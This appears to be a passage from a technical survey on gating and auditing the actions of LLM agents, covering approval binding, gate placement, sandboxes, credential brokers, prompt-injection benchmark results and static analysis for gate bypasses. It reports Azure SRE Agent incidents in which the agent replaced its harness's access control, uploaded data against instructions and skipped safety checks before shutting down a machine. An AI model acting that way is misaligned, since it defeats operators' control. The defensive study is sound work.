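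In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 fixed security advisories for three agent products. In twelve, the approval had never covered the action that ran, a problem that binding approvals to specific actions would address. In the other five, the approval had covered the action but remained valid after something it depended on, such as the contents of a script, had changed.

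The gate must check that each fact is current and that all the facts belong to the same approval. Santos-Grueiro describes a support ticket at version 7, for which someone gives approval 3. The ticket moves on to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. A gate that checked each fact separately could let the change through because approval 3 is still in force and approval 4 matches the current version, even though no valid approval covers the change.

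The last check and the action should also form one indivisible operation, so that nothing can change between them. This is straightforward when a single database holds both the approval and the record to be changed. If separate services hold them, Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same operation. An ordinary bank will not take part in such a scheme, so the office agent can lock its own register during a payment but can't entirely remove the gap between the check and the payment.

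Models do not reliably notice when permission is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks with the authorisation rule stated in the instructions, then withdrew permission partway through. Without a notification, all five mostly went ahead, even when one of their tools could have revealed the change. In a separate test with the LangChain framework, a check at the moment of each write stopped 28 unauthorised writes that the framework would otherwise have made. The check typically took less than a millisecond.

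*Mind the Gap* (2025) narrows the gap between check and action by combining the tool that checks something with the tool that acts on it. A language model first reads the tool descriptions and labels the pairs that could be vulnerable, so the method misses any pair the model overlooks. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this method and two others together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks. A check built into the write itself would reduce that share much more.

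### The audit record

The record should let someone reconstruct each decision without relying on the agent's account of it. For the €2,600 payment, it should include the resolved request, the user, the policy version, the verdict, the approval, the executor's final check and the bank's response, all under one identifier. It should also include refused requests, since repeated refusals may be the first sign that an attacker has steered the agent.

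The component that holds the credential must compare the approval record with the pending action before it does anything. *Guarded Commits* (2026) distinguishes log entries from permission to act because logs describe past events.

ASU makes tampering visible by including in each log entry a digest of the previous one, so changing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain. But such a chain can't reveal an action whose entry never reached the log, and one gate lost entries this way under load.

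### Jing's test of the whole sequence

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) examines this gate and measures most of the sequence in one system. A planner drafts actions, and a policy gate allows them, refuses them or asks for approval. An executor checks the approval again before acting. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule but has no part in individual decisions. Actions can arrive as typed requests or as command text. Each approval is tied to the exact bytes of the file that will run and can be used only once.

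Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous action, 31 attempts to change an action or misuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Jing ran them on eight versions of the system, from no protection to the complete design. A measure called "effective attack success" covers the disguised actions, excluding five that could not have run.

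As an alternative, Jing also tested simply prompting three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models judged 150 of the cases five times each.

| System | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% of 117 | 0% of 54 |
| Gate that matches command text | 43.6% of 117 | 0% of 54 |
| Full architecture | 30.8% of 117 | 0% of 54 |
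| Full architecture with file verification | 30.8% of 117 | 0% of 54 |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% of 117 | 11.1% of 54 |
| Prompt only, claude-opus-5 | 89.8% of 59 | 3.3% of 30 |
| Prompt only, deepseek-v4.1-flash | 94.9% of 59 | 0% of 30 |
| Prompt only, gpt-6-astra | 100% of 59 | 0% of 30 |

A version that accepted only typed requests let through 22.2% of attacks, but only 18 attacks could be put in that form, so the figure isn't comparable with the others.

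File verification addresses a different problem from disguised commands, so it made no difference to them. An earlier version of the gate had checked the description of an approved action but not the file that would run. In a live test, two of seven altered files deleted a decoy after approval. After the executor began checking the file's bytes, none of the seven ran, and the share of attacks blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3% across the 31 cases of altered actions and misused approvals. Jing also found that the gate originally accepted some approvals a second time. It blocked every replay once approvals became single-use. Design review had missed these faults, and only running the attacks exposed them.

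The prompt-only results look worse than they are because Jing counted a request for approval as if the action had gone ahead, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request. A model therefore failed a case if it stopped to ask, even though the prompt told it to. gpt-6-astra asked in 32.7% of all its calls and executed in the rest. Jing applied the same rule to the gate's requests for approval, so both sets of figures would improve if a person answered the requests well. The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. A gate made of ordinary code gives the same answer to the same request under the same policy.

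The fall from 30.8% to 7.7% came from the sandbox rather than the gate's own rules, and Jing calculated the lower figure from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. The two rates are close, but the five attacks were not the ones the model had predicted, so the match is weak evidence that the model is accurate. The 11.1% refusal rate for ordinary tasks is also a corrected figure. It was 20.4% before Jing removed five refusals that the real sandbox would not have made.

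The gate failed closed, refusing the action, in only 87.5% of the fault cases. Its log also lost entries when several processes wrote to it at once: 9.66% with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. A lock and a forced write to disk eliminated the loss in later tests but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The program that read the log skipped damaged lines without warning, so an auditor would not have known that anything was missing.

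Jing worked alone on one Windows computer and has submitted the paper to a journal, but it has not yet been reviewed. Jing also tested the prompts and the gate on different samples of cases. The exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. The evidence for the effect of file verification is stronger, because Jing compared two versions that differed only in file verification.

### How long an approval lasts

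Jing's approvals expire when the action they permit ends. Coding agents often let the user allow an action from then on, which avoids repeated questions but turns one decision into a standing rule.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, read the source code of eight production coding agents to find out what such a rule contains. Four of them store permissions for later use, in very different forms:

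- Goose stores only the name of the tool.
- Gemini CLI stores the name of the program, so an approval to change the permissions of one file covers the same program on any file.
- Codex stores the opening words of the command. The rule applies in later sessions and in other projects, and keeps no trace of the task or the reason for the approval.
- OpenCode stores the exact command and applies it only within the same project.

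Of the other four, Cline and Continue rely on settings, OpenHands keeps approvals for one conversation and Aider stores only refusals.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how quickly these rules accumulate. They took actions that need approval in a fresh installation and measured the share that ran without an approval prompt after a number of ordinary tasks. In Goose, all of them did after one task. In Gemini CLI, the share was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. Codex and OpenCode reached only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

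A simulation tested different kinds of approval rule on 508 prompt injection cases from AgentDojo, after 64 ordinary tasks. With rules that covered a whole tool, attacks succeeded in up to 35.1% of cases, depending on the model. Rules for an exact resource, such as one recipient or one file, reduced the maximum to 3.9%. Approvals that ended with the current task stopped every attack, partly because the benchmark's harmful actions never belong to the current task. Two of the six models rarely attempted the harmful action, so the rules made almost no difference for them.

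Even an exact rule has a weakness when the command stays the same but the code it runs changes. A user may approve a test script on Monday, and someone may rewrite it by Friday. Zhang and colleagues tried changes of this general kind in 55 cases with Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, and stored approvals raised attack success by an average of 24.9 percentage points. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined seven agent frameworks, and in all of them permissions could remain in force after an update replaced a tool's code. A stored approval therefore needs digests of both the request and the code it covers, and the gate should require new approval when either changes.

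A standing rule may also do more than spare the user a question. In the Codex version that Li tested, the agent ran commands that matched a user's allow rule outside the read-only sandbox the user had chosen. The sandbox alone had kept all 55 of Li's test commands for inspection tools from making lasting changes to files, but 39 of them ran outside it once the allow rules were in place.

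## At which layer should the gate sit?

In Li's Codex test, the allow rule and the sandbox worked at different layers. The rule matched a command, and the sandbox limited the command's effects.

Placing a gate involves a trade-off between recognising an action and covering all its effects. A gate near the model receives actions in terms that a policy can use, such as a payment of €1,240 to Bakker for a particular invoice, but it receives only the actions that the agent declares. A gate near the operating system or the network also covers undeclared actions, such as a deletion hidden in a script, but it receives them as file operations and network requests that reveal little about their purpose.

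Developers have used five main positions. For the payment to Bakker, they compare as follows:

| Position of the gate | What it can inspect | What it misses | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper or hook in the agent framework | The model's call to `pay_invoice`, with supplier, amount and invoice number | Code in the same process that opens a file or connection directly | Everything in the process, including skills and libraries |
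| Proxy between the agent and its tool servers | The same call, as a message to a server | Connections that don't use the proxy, and what the tool does after the call | The proxy, the network set-up and the tool servers |
| Broker that alone holds the credentials | A request to use the bank credential | Actions that need no credential, such as an upload to a public website | The broker, and the bank's limits on the credential |
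| Interception of system calls | The file, process and network operations of the code that pays | The purpose of an operation, and its effects on other machines | The operating system's kernel and the interceptor |
| Control of a sandbox's input and output | A web request to the bank | The purpose of the request, and any channel the operator left open | The virtual machine, its host and the monitor |

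### Inside the agent framework

A wrapper is the easiest gate to install. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents one that a developer adds to an agent program with two lines of code. The wrapper changes the libraries the program uses to communicate with the model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the changed library pauses the agent, sends the call to a separate gateway and waits for a decision.

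The gateway extracts all text from the call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and checks it against 22 patterns for known dangers such as hostile database commands and sensitive file names. It then applies the company's own policies. It can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person, who has five minutes to answer.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite assembled by Yuan and colleagues. It also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls; all 6 were database queries that contained an "or" condition. The median delay was 8.3 ms per call. Because the suite was drawn from documented techniques, the perfect score is weak evidence of how AEGIS would handle attacks that match no known pattern.

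AEGIS makes its decisions in a separate service, but the code that enforces them runs in the agent's own process. Yuan and colleagues state that AEGIS does not protect against calls made outside the modified libraries. In the office agent, AEGIS would check the model's call to `pay_invoice`. If `update_site` opened its own connection, AEGIS would not intercept it, because the model's reply would contain no call for that connection.

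In April, Microsoft (2026) announced a broader product of this type, the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit. It can act as middleware, code that the framework runs between the model's request for a tool and the tool itself. In May, Microsoft (2026) published an example for its own agent framework that adds policy checks, a list of allowed tools and an audit log "in the same process" as the agent.

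Microsoft's *Architecture* describes the Python interpreter as the toolkit's enforcement boundary, so the toolkit, like Agent OS Kernel, gives little protection against hostile code in the same process. For high-security use, Microsoft recommends running each agent in its own container, with the middleware inside. The container limits what hostile code can reach, but the middleware still shares a process with the code it governs.

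Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* is unusually frank about other gaps:

- If nobody has loaded a policy, the toolkit allows every action, and its dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". This is the opposite of a fail-safe default. A strict mode refuses anything that no rule permits, and the toolkit does refuse an action if an error interrupts the policy check.
- The toolkit judges each call separately. An agent that may read the customer database and may post messages can do one after the other and publish the customer list.
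- It doesn't track credentials. A token that the agent received for one task remains available during the next.
- Its log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action worked.

According to Microsoft, a policy check takes less than 0.1 ms, and this is the only overhead for one agent in one process. Messages between agents on a network add another 5 to 50 ms, mainly for cryptography and transmission.

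### Between the agent and its tool servers

Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for tools offered by separate servers. Microsoft points out that the protocol has no built-in step for checking whether a call is permitted before the server runs it. A proxy can add this check. The agent connects to the proxy as if it were the tool server, and the proxy forwards only permitted calls.

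Developers can also use the Agent Governance Toolkit in this position, where it scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, checks each call and inspects the server's replies. A proxy in its own process is better protected than middleware because code in the agent's process can't rewrite it.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a proxy called the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which blocks a call if it fails any of four sets of checks.

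1. **Fixed limits.** ARM refuses access to protected files, arguments that appear to contain a credential, very long arguments and more than 100 calls to one tool in a session. It also stores a digest of each tool's input format at first use and refuses the tool if the format later changes.
2. **Origins of data.** ARM keeps a graph of which results went into which calls. A call gets the lowest trust level of anything it derives from, even if the data passed through several tools on the way. The graph also includes refused calls, since an agent can leak what it learned from a refusal.
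3. **Limits derived from the input format.** A free-text field such as `note` may hold at most 100 characters, because an attacker could hide stolen data there.
4. **The operator's rules.** These set which tools the session may use, how often and with what values.

The graph can treat parts of one result differently. Suppose a tool returns a supplier's record in which the company has confirmed the name but the email address came from outside. ARM can refuse a message to that address and still let the agent use the name. This works only if someone has given the two fields different trust levels. Otherwise both take the record's level.

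Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attacks. ARM blocked all three, and a version with a simpler record of origins missed all three, so the graph can catch these kinds of attack. The checks took less than 1 ms, and the code that enforces them is short enough to inspect, at about 910 lines. The test did not measure how many legitimate calls ARM would refuse in normal use. Refusals could be frequent, because ARM treats the call after any refusal as suspect.

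The paper claims complete mediation on the grounds that ARM is the only proxy between the agent and its tools. Chinaei acknowledges that this depends on routing every call through the proxy, "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee". A shell tool that runs on the agent's own machine, or a skill with a direct connection, would make the claim false without any change to ARM. An administrator can enforce the assumption by blocking all the agent's other connections, but that requires a control at a lower layer.

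### A broker that alone holds the credentials

Another approach is to let code send requests but withhold the credential that makes them work. A separate component, the broker, adds the credential after checking the request. If `update_site` gained a network connection, it could contact the bank but not pay anyone, because the bank rejects requests without the credential.

In August 2026, Microsoft described how it came to use a broker in Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In the first design, the harness, tools, credentials and model-written code all shared one machine, and several things went wrong without any attacker being involved.

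During an early test, the agent's GitHub access token expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure from it and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens. In doing so, the agent replaced the part of the harness that was supposed to control what access it had.

In another test, the agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet and uploaded the screenshot to it. Nothing on the network blocked the upload, although the agent's instructions prohibited it.

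Microsoft then divided the system so that planning and orchestration stay in a trusted runtime, while tools and model-written code run in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Each agent has its own microVM, where it can install programs and run any code but can't reach the harness's files. A control outside the microVM blocks all outgoing connections except those the operator permits.

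The tools inside still have to log in to other services. If they held real credentials, any code in the microVM could take them. A tool such as `git`, which transfers code, therefore asks for a credential in its usual way but receives only a handle, a string with no value elsewhere. The exchange works like this:

1. The tool sends its request with the handle to the egress proxy, which controls traffic leaving the microVM.
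2. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, that it matches the destination and the operation, and that nobody has used it before.
3. The proxy puts a short-lived real credential into the request and sends it on.
4. The handle stops working.

A handle for sending changes to one branch of one repository can't give access to another repository or to repository settings. It resembles the single-use permit that `submit` issues, but applies to a network request instead of an invoice.

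The broker doesn't stop secrets that arrive as data. The agent once found a customer's credential in a repository, included it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder that the credential was off limits. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it.

A broker also cannot detect whether an authorised action is a mistake. The agent was instructed to complete five safety checks before shutting down virtual machines. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent relied on its memory of a similar case and shut down a machine anyway. Its access was valid throughout. For now, a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions altogether. Microsoft is building a separate component that will assess the operation, its target and the supporting evidence, so that low-risk changes can go ahead without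 human approval.

Microsoft doesn't publish the success rate of attacks on the new design or measure its overhead, so outsiders can't judge how well it works. The failures Microsoft reports are more informative, since a company has little reason to invent them.

A broker also has to know who is asking. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels of authority: the person, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tool. For Surapani and colleagues, the important question is whether the right party authorised this particular action within the task it delegated, which an agent's valid credential doesn't establish.

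The gate's layer matters most when several people share an agent, because a user with few rights could act with the agent's greater ones. In Azure SRE Agent, the user's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available for the request. The system may narrow that authority further but must never widen it.

Cloud platforms have identity controls that can serve the same purpose. Tiwari writes in the blog post *Agent guardrails, action gates, harnesses, and governance* that Amazon's AgentCore can tie each session to the identity of a user or other actor, and that operators can combine this with the access-control roles in Amazon's cloud. The cloud service then refuses any request outside the role, whichever code sent it. A role much broader than the task still gives the agent too much power.

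### Intercepting system calls

A gate in the framework or at a proxy has no control over what a tool does after the gate passes it the call. *AgentBouncer* gives the example of a tool called `validate_patch`, which checks a code change, as described, and then silently deletes a system file that holds group passwords. Neither the call nor the result contains anything suspicious, but deleting the file requires a system call.

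*AgentBouncer* uses a standard Linux kernel feature to pause selected system calls before they take effect. It reduces each call to an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the operation reads or writes. A list of 60 general permissions covers routine needs such as loading system libraries. If neither this list nor an earlier decision covers an operation, a language model judges whether it is safe and whether the task needs it. The model receives the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for the call. If the model refuses, the tool gets an ordinary "permission denied" error and can often continue.

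The list matters because even simple programs make many system calls. An ordinary coding task required an average of 28,167 decisions, and the model had to make only 7.8 of them.

A gate at the system-call level needs an extra component to check network traffic, because installing a package and sending out a stolen file can both appear there as an encrypted connection to a numerical address. *AgentBouncer* therefore blocks direct outside connections and forces traffic through a proxy, which decrypts web requests and passes on their addresses and contents for checking.

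The evaluation used 340 attacks, divided equally among four routes: an instruction in the task, a malicious tool, a script planted on the machine, and code hidden in the repository to run during normal tests. The comparison included three defences. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to tool calls. Drift has a model compare each tool call with a plan. AgentSentinel watches what happens while a tool runs and kills the process if it finds something harmful.

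| Defence | Injected instructions that succeeded | Malicious tools | Planted scripts | Poisoned repositories | Ordinary tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| AgentSpec | 6% | 89% | 0% | 20% | 64% |
| Drift | 34% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| AgentSentinel | 16% | 51% | 26% | 42% | 76% |
| *AgentBouncer* | 13% | 7% | 15% | 7% | 73% |

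Drift stopped about two-thirds of the injected instructions but none of the attacks inside a tool or script. AgentSpec's good results on planted scripts came from a rule that refused every Python command, including harmless ones. AgentSentinel could detect hidden actions, but it acted only after they had occurred, and in 24 attacks the full damage had already been done. These results support intercepting actions before they take effect, at a layer where hidden actions are visible.

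The attacks that got past *AgentBouncer* show the disadvantage of that layer. Most of them used steps that looked harmless individually, such as reading a configuration file. The model doesn't see the text that a program writes to a file, and 5 of 20 attempts to add malicious code to a start-up file succeeded. When the researchers removed the model and refused everything outside the list, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8% of its ordinary tasks. The gate got its coverage from the low layer, but it was usable because it also had information about the task and the tool call.

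The researchers tested their own system with one coding agent. With a different model, the overall attack success rate fell from 10.6% to 7.6%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a single model. The design trusts the kernel, the installed system programs and the agent program itself, and it checks only what tools do. If an attacker took over an office agent's planner process, the design would therefore not contain that agent. If `send_payment` ran on another server, the local gate could examine the request to that server but none of the request's later effects.

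*AgentBouncer* added an average of 47 seconds (79%) and $0.0036 (38%) to each task. The model's decisions took about 25 of those seconds.

### Controlling the sandbox boundary

The last position treats the entire agent as untrusted, including its planner and model. *Kairos* runs the agent in a microVM, and a monitor checks what passes between the microVM and the outside. The microVM has three channels: the folder the agent works on, the network, and the terminal where the user gives it a task. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent has just written all reach the monitor as the same kinds of file operations or network requests. The monitor ignores temporary files inside the microVM because they affect nothing outside it.

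The policy first checks whether a rule forbids an action. If none does, it checks whether the values that determine the action, such as a recipient's address, come from a trusted source, and whether the action's data may go to its destination. If both conditions hold, the monitor releases the action. If either fails, it defers the decision, because the action may still be legitimate.

Suppose an online guide tells a coding agent to install a script that will run whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects need such scripts, so refusing them all would interfere with normal work. An attacker may have written this one, though. *Kairos* lets the agent continue without making the new file permanent:

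1. It writes the script to a temporary copy of the folder that only the agent can read. The real folder doesn't change.
2. The agent continues and saves a version of the code, which runs the script.
3. The script tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. The policy refuses this request at once.
4. A second language model, or a person, reviews the deferred file together with this new evidence. It rejects the script, and the monitor discards the file.

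Network requests are harder to hold because they can't take effect on a copy. If a request would change something elsewhere, *Kairos* can hold it and give the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer, for example to read a web page, the decision has to come before the request leaves. The monitor also has to report a refusal to the agent, or the agent may continue as if the action had happened.

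The office agent could therefore prepare other work while a payment waited at the boundary. But the prototype can hold only one group of connected actions at a time, so a second request that changes something would force a decision on the first.

*Kairos* separates two claims. The first is confinement, meaning that nothing leaves the microVM unless the monitor releases it, even if the agent is wholly hostile. This holds if the monitored channels are the only ones and the host and monitor work correctly. The second claim, that the monitor releases only authorised actions, is not guaranteed. The monitor identifies where a value came from by comparing it with text the agent has read, so an agent could mislead it by disguising the value. The reviewing model can also make mistakes or be manipulated by hostile text.

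This difference also matters for misbehavior that prompt injection doesn't cause. *Kairos* cites the 2026 incidents in which laboratories' agents compromised systems far outside their tasks as a reason for confinement that does not depend on why an agent misbehaves.

On AgentDojo, *Kairos* lowered attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with the monitor and 82.7% without it. In the same comparison, CaMeL allowed only 0.2% of attacks but completed 38.0% of tasks. Refusing all deferred actions gave about the same security as reviewing them, but reduced task completion to 42.7%. Most of the protection therefore came from the policy, while reviewing deferred actions let the agent complete more tasks.

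However, AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory, so there was no real boundary to monitor. An adapter gave *Kairos* each tool's name and arguments, which are clearer information than the monitor would get from files and web requests. The results are therefore evidence about the policy and the reviewing model, but not about how well the monitor recognises an action's purpose at an actual sandbox boundary.

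In a test where an attacker rewrote its text over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. On open-ended tasks under attack, holding actions reduced task completion more, from 55.5% to 37.1%.

The measured delay on the real channels was about 1.9 ms for a file operation and 1.15 ms for a web request. The reviewing model increased the number of tokens by 17.7% on ordinary AgentDojo tasks. These figures don't support a simple ranking of layers by overhead, because AEGIS and ARM measure calls while *AgentBouncer* measures complete tasks. In both of the lower-layer systems, much of the overhead comes from consulting a language model, so it depends heavily on how many decisions ordinary rules can settle.

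### Combining layers into one route

Azure SRE Agent had another flaw after its controls moved outside the microVM. Microsoft found that an action blocked through one tool was still possible through a channel that didn't run the checks attached to that tool. The company has closed this gap, but the same mistake can recur whenever someone adds a tool.

One response is to put a check on every channel. The company then has several gates, and someone has to keep their policies consistent. A better response is to make every channel lead to the same decision. For payments, the office agent could do this with four enforcement points:

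1. A sandbox contains the planner and skills. Its boundary blocks direct connections to the bank and lets payment proposals reach only `submit`.
2. `submit` checks the supplier, the amount and the invoice, and issues a single-use permit for the exact payment.
3. A broker holds the bank credential. It adds the credential only to a payment that matches an unused permit.
4. The bank limits that credential to payments from one company account.

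Only `submit` needs invoice-specific logic. The sandbox and the broker ensure that no payment reaches the bank without approval from `submit`. The three components still form a single entry point because every payment follows the same governed route.

The permit is essential. If the broker accepted requests to the bank without one, a skill in the sandbox could bypass the company's policy by sending a payment straight to the broker, which would check the destination but not the supplier.

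The separate points also limit the effect of a mistake. If `submit` approved the wrong supplier, the bank's limits would still protect the company's other accounts. If hostile code took over the planner, it would still have neither the credential nor a direct connection. Jing's results are consistent with this, since adding a sandbox sharply lowered the calculated success of disguised attacks. None of the evaluations described here measures all four points together, so the case for their combined protection rests on design reasoning and tests of the parts.

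Which layers an agent needs depends on what it can run. If the model can only choose among a few reviewed tools, a proxy and a broker may be enough, provided the tools have no other connections. If the agent can run shell commands or its own code, a wrapper or proxy alone can't cover everything it does, so it needs a boundary outside that code and a higher-level gate that interprets its actions.

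The boundary also has to cover the office agent's connections to the model service and the mailbox. *Kairos* logs traffic to the model provider but releases it without a policy check, because it assumes the provider doesn't cooperate with the attacker. A company that can't accept that assumption could run the model inside the sandbox, but the mailbox connection would still need its own restrictions.

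## How can static analysis show that no code path avoids the gate?

Static analysis examines program code without running it, so it can find a route around the gate before anyone uses the agent. A sandbox, by contrast, blocks a forbidden connection when code tries to open it. Static analysis matters most when the skills and the executor share a process, because then only convention stops a skill from calling the executor directly.

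### The property as a graph problem

A call graph has a node for every function in a program and an edge from one function to another if the first may call the second. Some functions are privileged sinks, meaning a privileged action takes effect when they run. To test a gate, an analyst removes its node from the graph and follows the remaining edges from the skills. If this search reaches a sink, the path it took is a possible bypass. If it reaches none, every path in the graph from a skill to a sink goes through the gate.

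The search is quick even for a large program, since it follows each call at most once. Building a graph of every call the program can make is much harder. A missing edge can hide a real bypass, while an edge for a call that never happens causes at worst a false alarm. An analysis meant to prove that no bypass exists therefore has to add an edge whenever it can't rule the call out.

The search should start from every function in a skill, including those that the planner never calls directly. Suppose a skill passes `submit` one of its functions to format the bank's confirmation. Only the gate calls that function, so when the analyst removes the gate, the only path to the function disappears too. A search that starts from the function still finds any sink that function can reach.

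Code can also contain a gate that nothing uses yet. In *reference_monitor.rs*, a file in the Rust agent library imp_core, a central type decides whether a tool action may proceed. A comment describes the first version as a facade and leaves routing tool execution through it to later work. Until tool execution went through the monitor, removing the monitor from the graph would have left every path to a tool intact.

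### Finding and removing `quick_post`

Suppose the company runs the whole office agent in one Python process. Before `submit` existed, someone wrote a helper called `quick_post`, which tells the web host to discard its stored copy of a page. It calls `requests.post`, a function in a widely used network library. The `update_site` skill now sends its page changes through `submit`, but it still calls the old helper by way of `refresh_cache`. The relevant part of the call graph looks like this:

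```text
pay_invoice    -> submit
update_site    -> submit, refresh_cache
refresh_cache  -> quick_post
quick_post     -> requests.post
submit         -> execute
execute        -> send_payment, write_file, http_post
send_payment   -> requests.post
http_post      -> requests.post
write_file     -> open
```

The sinks here are `requests.post` and `open`, Python's built-in function for opening files. Both are lower-level than the executor's own functions. If the analyst listed only `send_payment`, `write_file` and `http_post` as sinks, the search would miss `quick_post`, which calls none of them. With the lower-level list, the search also finds a skill that calls `send_payment` directly, because that function leads to a call to `requests.post`.

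The query itself is short:

```python
from collections import deque

def routes_around(gate, calls, starts, sinks):
    queue = deque([f] for f in starts)
    seen = set(starts)
    while queue:
        path = queue.popleft()
        if path[-1] in sinks:
            yield path
            continue
        for callee in calls.get(path[-1], ()):
            if callee != gate and callee not in seen:
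                seen.add(callee)
                queue.append(path + [callee])
```

Starting from the three skills, it returns one path:

```text
update_site -> refresh_cache -> quick_post -> requests.post
```

To fix this, a developer changes `refresh_cache` to pass `submit` a proposal for `http_post`, deletes `quick_post`, and adds a policy rule that permits the web host's address. Calling `submit` inside `quick_post` but leaving the call to `requests.post` in place would not be enough, because the helper could still send anything regardless of what `submit` returned.

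The developer then has to run the query again, because it returns only one shortest path to each sink and may have left out a second route to `requests.post`.

### Import rules and linting

Nothing yet prevents the next developer from writing another `quick_post`. The cheapest protection is a rule about which modules may import a network library or the executor. The following script enforces one in continuous integration, the automatic checks that run when someone proposes a change to the code:

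```python
import ast, sys
from pathlib import Path

ROOT = Path("office_agent")
TRUSTED = {"gate.py", "executor.py", "model_client.py", "mailbox.py"}
FORBIDDEN = ("requests.", "httpx.", "urllib.", "http.", "socket.",
             "subprocess.", "importlib.", "office_agent.executor.")

errors = []
for file in ROOT.rglob("*.py"):
    if file.relative_to(ROOT).as_posix() in TRUSTED:
        continue
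    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(file.read_text())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            names = [a.name for a in node.names]
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            names = [f"{node.module}.{a.name}" for a in node.names]
        else:
            continue
        relative = getattr(node, "level", 0) > 0
        for name in names:
            if relative or (name + ".").startswith(FORBIDDEN):
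                errors.append(f"{file}:{node.lineno} imports {name}")

sys.exit("\n".join(errors) or 0)
```

The trusted files include the agent's connections to the model service and the mailbox, which already belong to the trusted computing base. The script rejects relative imports because they could refer to the executor in another form. A stricter version would list the modules that a skill may import and reject all others, so a network library nobody had thought of would fail the check.

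Some languages enforce this kind of rule themselves. For example, Go won't compile code that imports a package from another project's `internal` directory.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit blocks direct imports of cryptographic libraries outside designated security modules, so other code has to use an audited signing library, according to the Microsoft blog post *Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents* (mosiddi, 2026). The check runs on the developer's computer before each commit. It runs again on the server when someone proposes a change, because a developer can avoid the local check by never installing it or by editing a file on the website. No one can merge the change until a final job succeeds, and that job fails if any other job failed.

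The toolkit's checks also cover policy files. mosiddi gives the example of a typo that silently disables every rule that forbids something. Import rules and call graphs wouldn't reveal this, because the code would still send every action through the gate, which would now allow them all.

Import rules have two obvious gaps. Some sinks, such as `open`, need no import. A permitted module may also offer more than its author intended. For example, if `mailbox` contains a general function for sending data, a skill can import `mailbox` and call that function.

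A linter that reads the syntax tree, the parsed structure of the source code, can check calls as well as imports. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) describes one that comes with SoundGate, an external gate for agent frameworks. Developers register the functions that have outside effects, and the linter flags any direct call to them outside the wrapper that consults the gate. It can't detect calls whose target the program chooses at run time, or calls inside third-party libraries. Khan claims only that the linter makes accidental bypass less likely, and recommends relying on the wrapper and linter only where the operating system can't force actions through the gate.

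A linter normally checks each call in isolation. In `update_site`, the call to `refresh_cache` looks harmless, and a linter not configured to treat `requests.post` as a sink would accept `quick_post` as well. Call-graph analysis connects the steps across files, but it has to resolve what each call refers to. For a call such as `client.post()`, this depends on the type of `client`. A conservative tool that can't determine the type adds an edge to every method called `post`, which may produce many false alarms.

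### The check must decide the effect

Removing the gate's node from a call graph can't find mistakes inside the gate, and it doesn't suit designs in which a function requests permission and then performs the action itself. Both cases need a control-flow graph, in which the nodes are statements and the edges show which statement can run next.

One statement dominates another if every path from the start of the function to the second passes through the first. The policy check should therefore dominate the privileged action, but dominance alone isn't enough. These three fragments each contain a different fault:

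```python
# An urgent payment skips the check
if not request.urgent:
    if policy(request) != ALLOW:
        return refuse()
send(request)

# The check always runs, but its answer has no effect
verdict = policy(request)
log(verdict)
send(request)

# The code checks one request and sends another
if policy(request) != ALLOW:
    return refuse()
request = load_request(request.id)
send(request)
```

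The check doesn't dominate `send` in the urgent payment, and although it does in the fragment that only logs the verdict, `send` still runs after a refusal. An analyst can detect both faults by removing the branch that the program takes when the policy allows a request. If `send` is still reachable, some path performs the action without permission.

The fragment that reloads the request passes this test, because `send` runs only after the policy has allowed something. Finding its fault requires data-flow analysis, which records where each value comes from and whether it can change. The analysis must also track other references to the same object, since another part of the program might alter `request` after the check without reassigning that name.

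The control-flow graph also needs edges for errors. If the policy check times out and the surrounding code catches the error and continues, there is a path to `send` on which the check never returned a decision.

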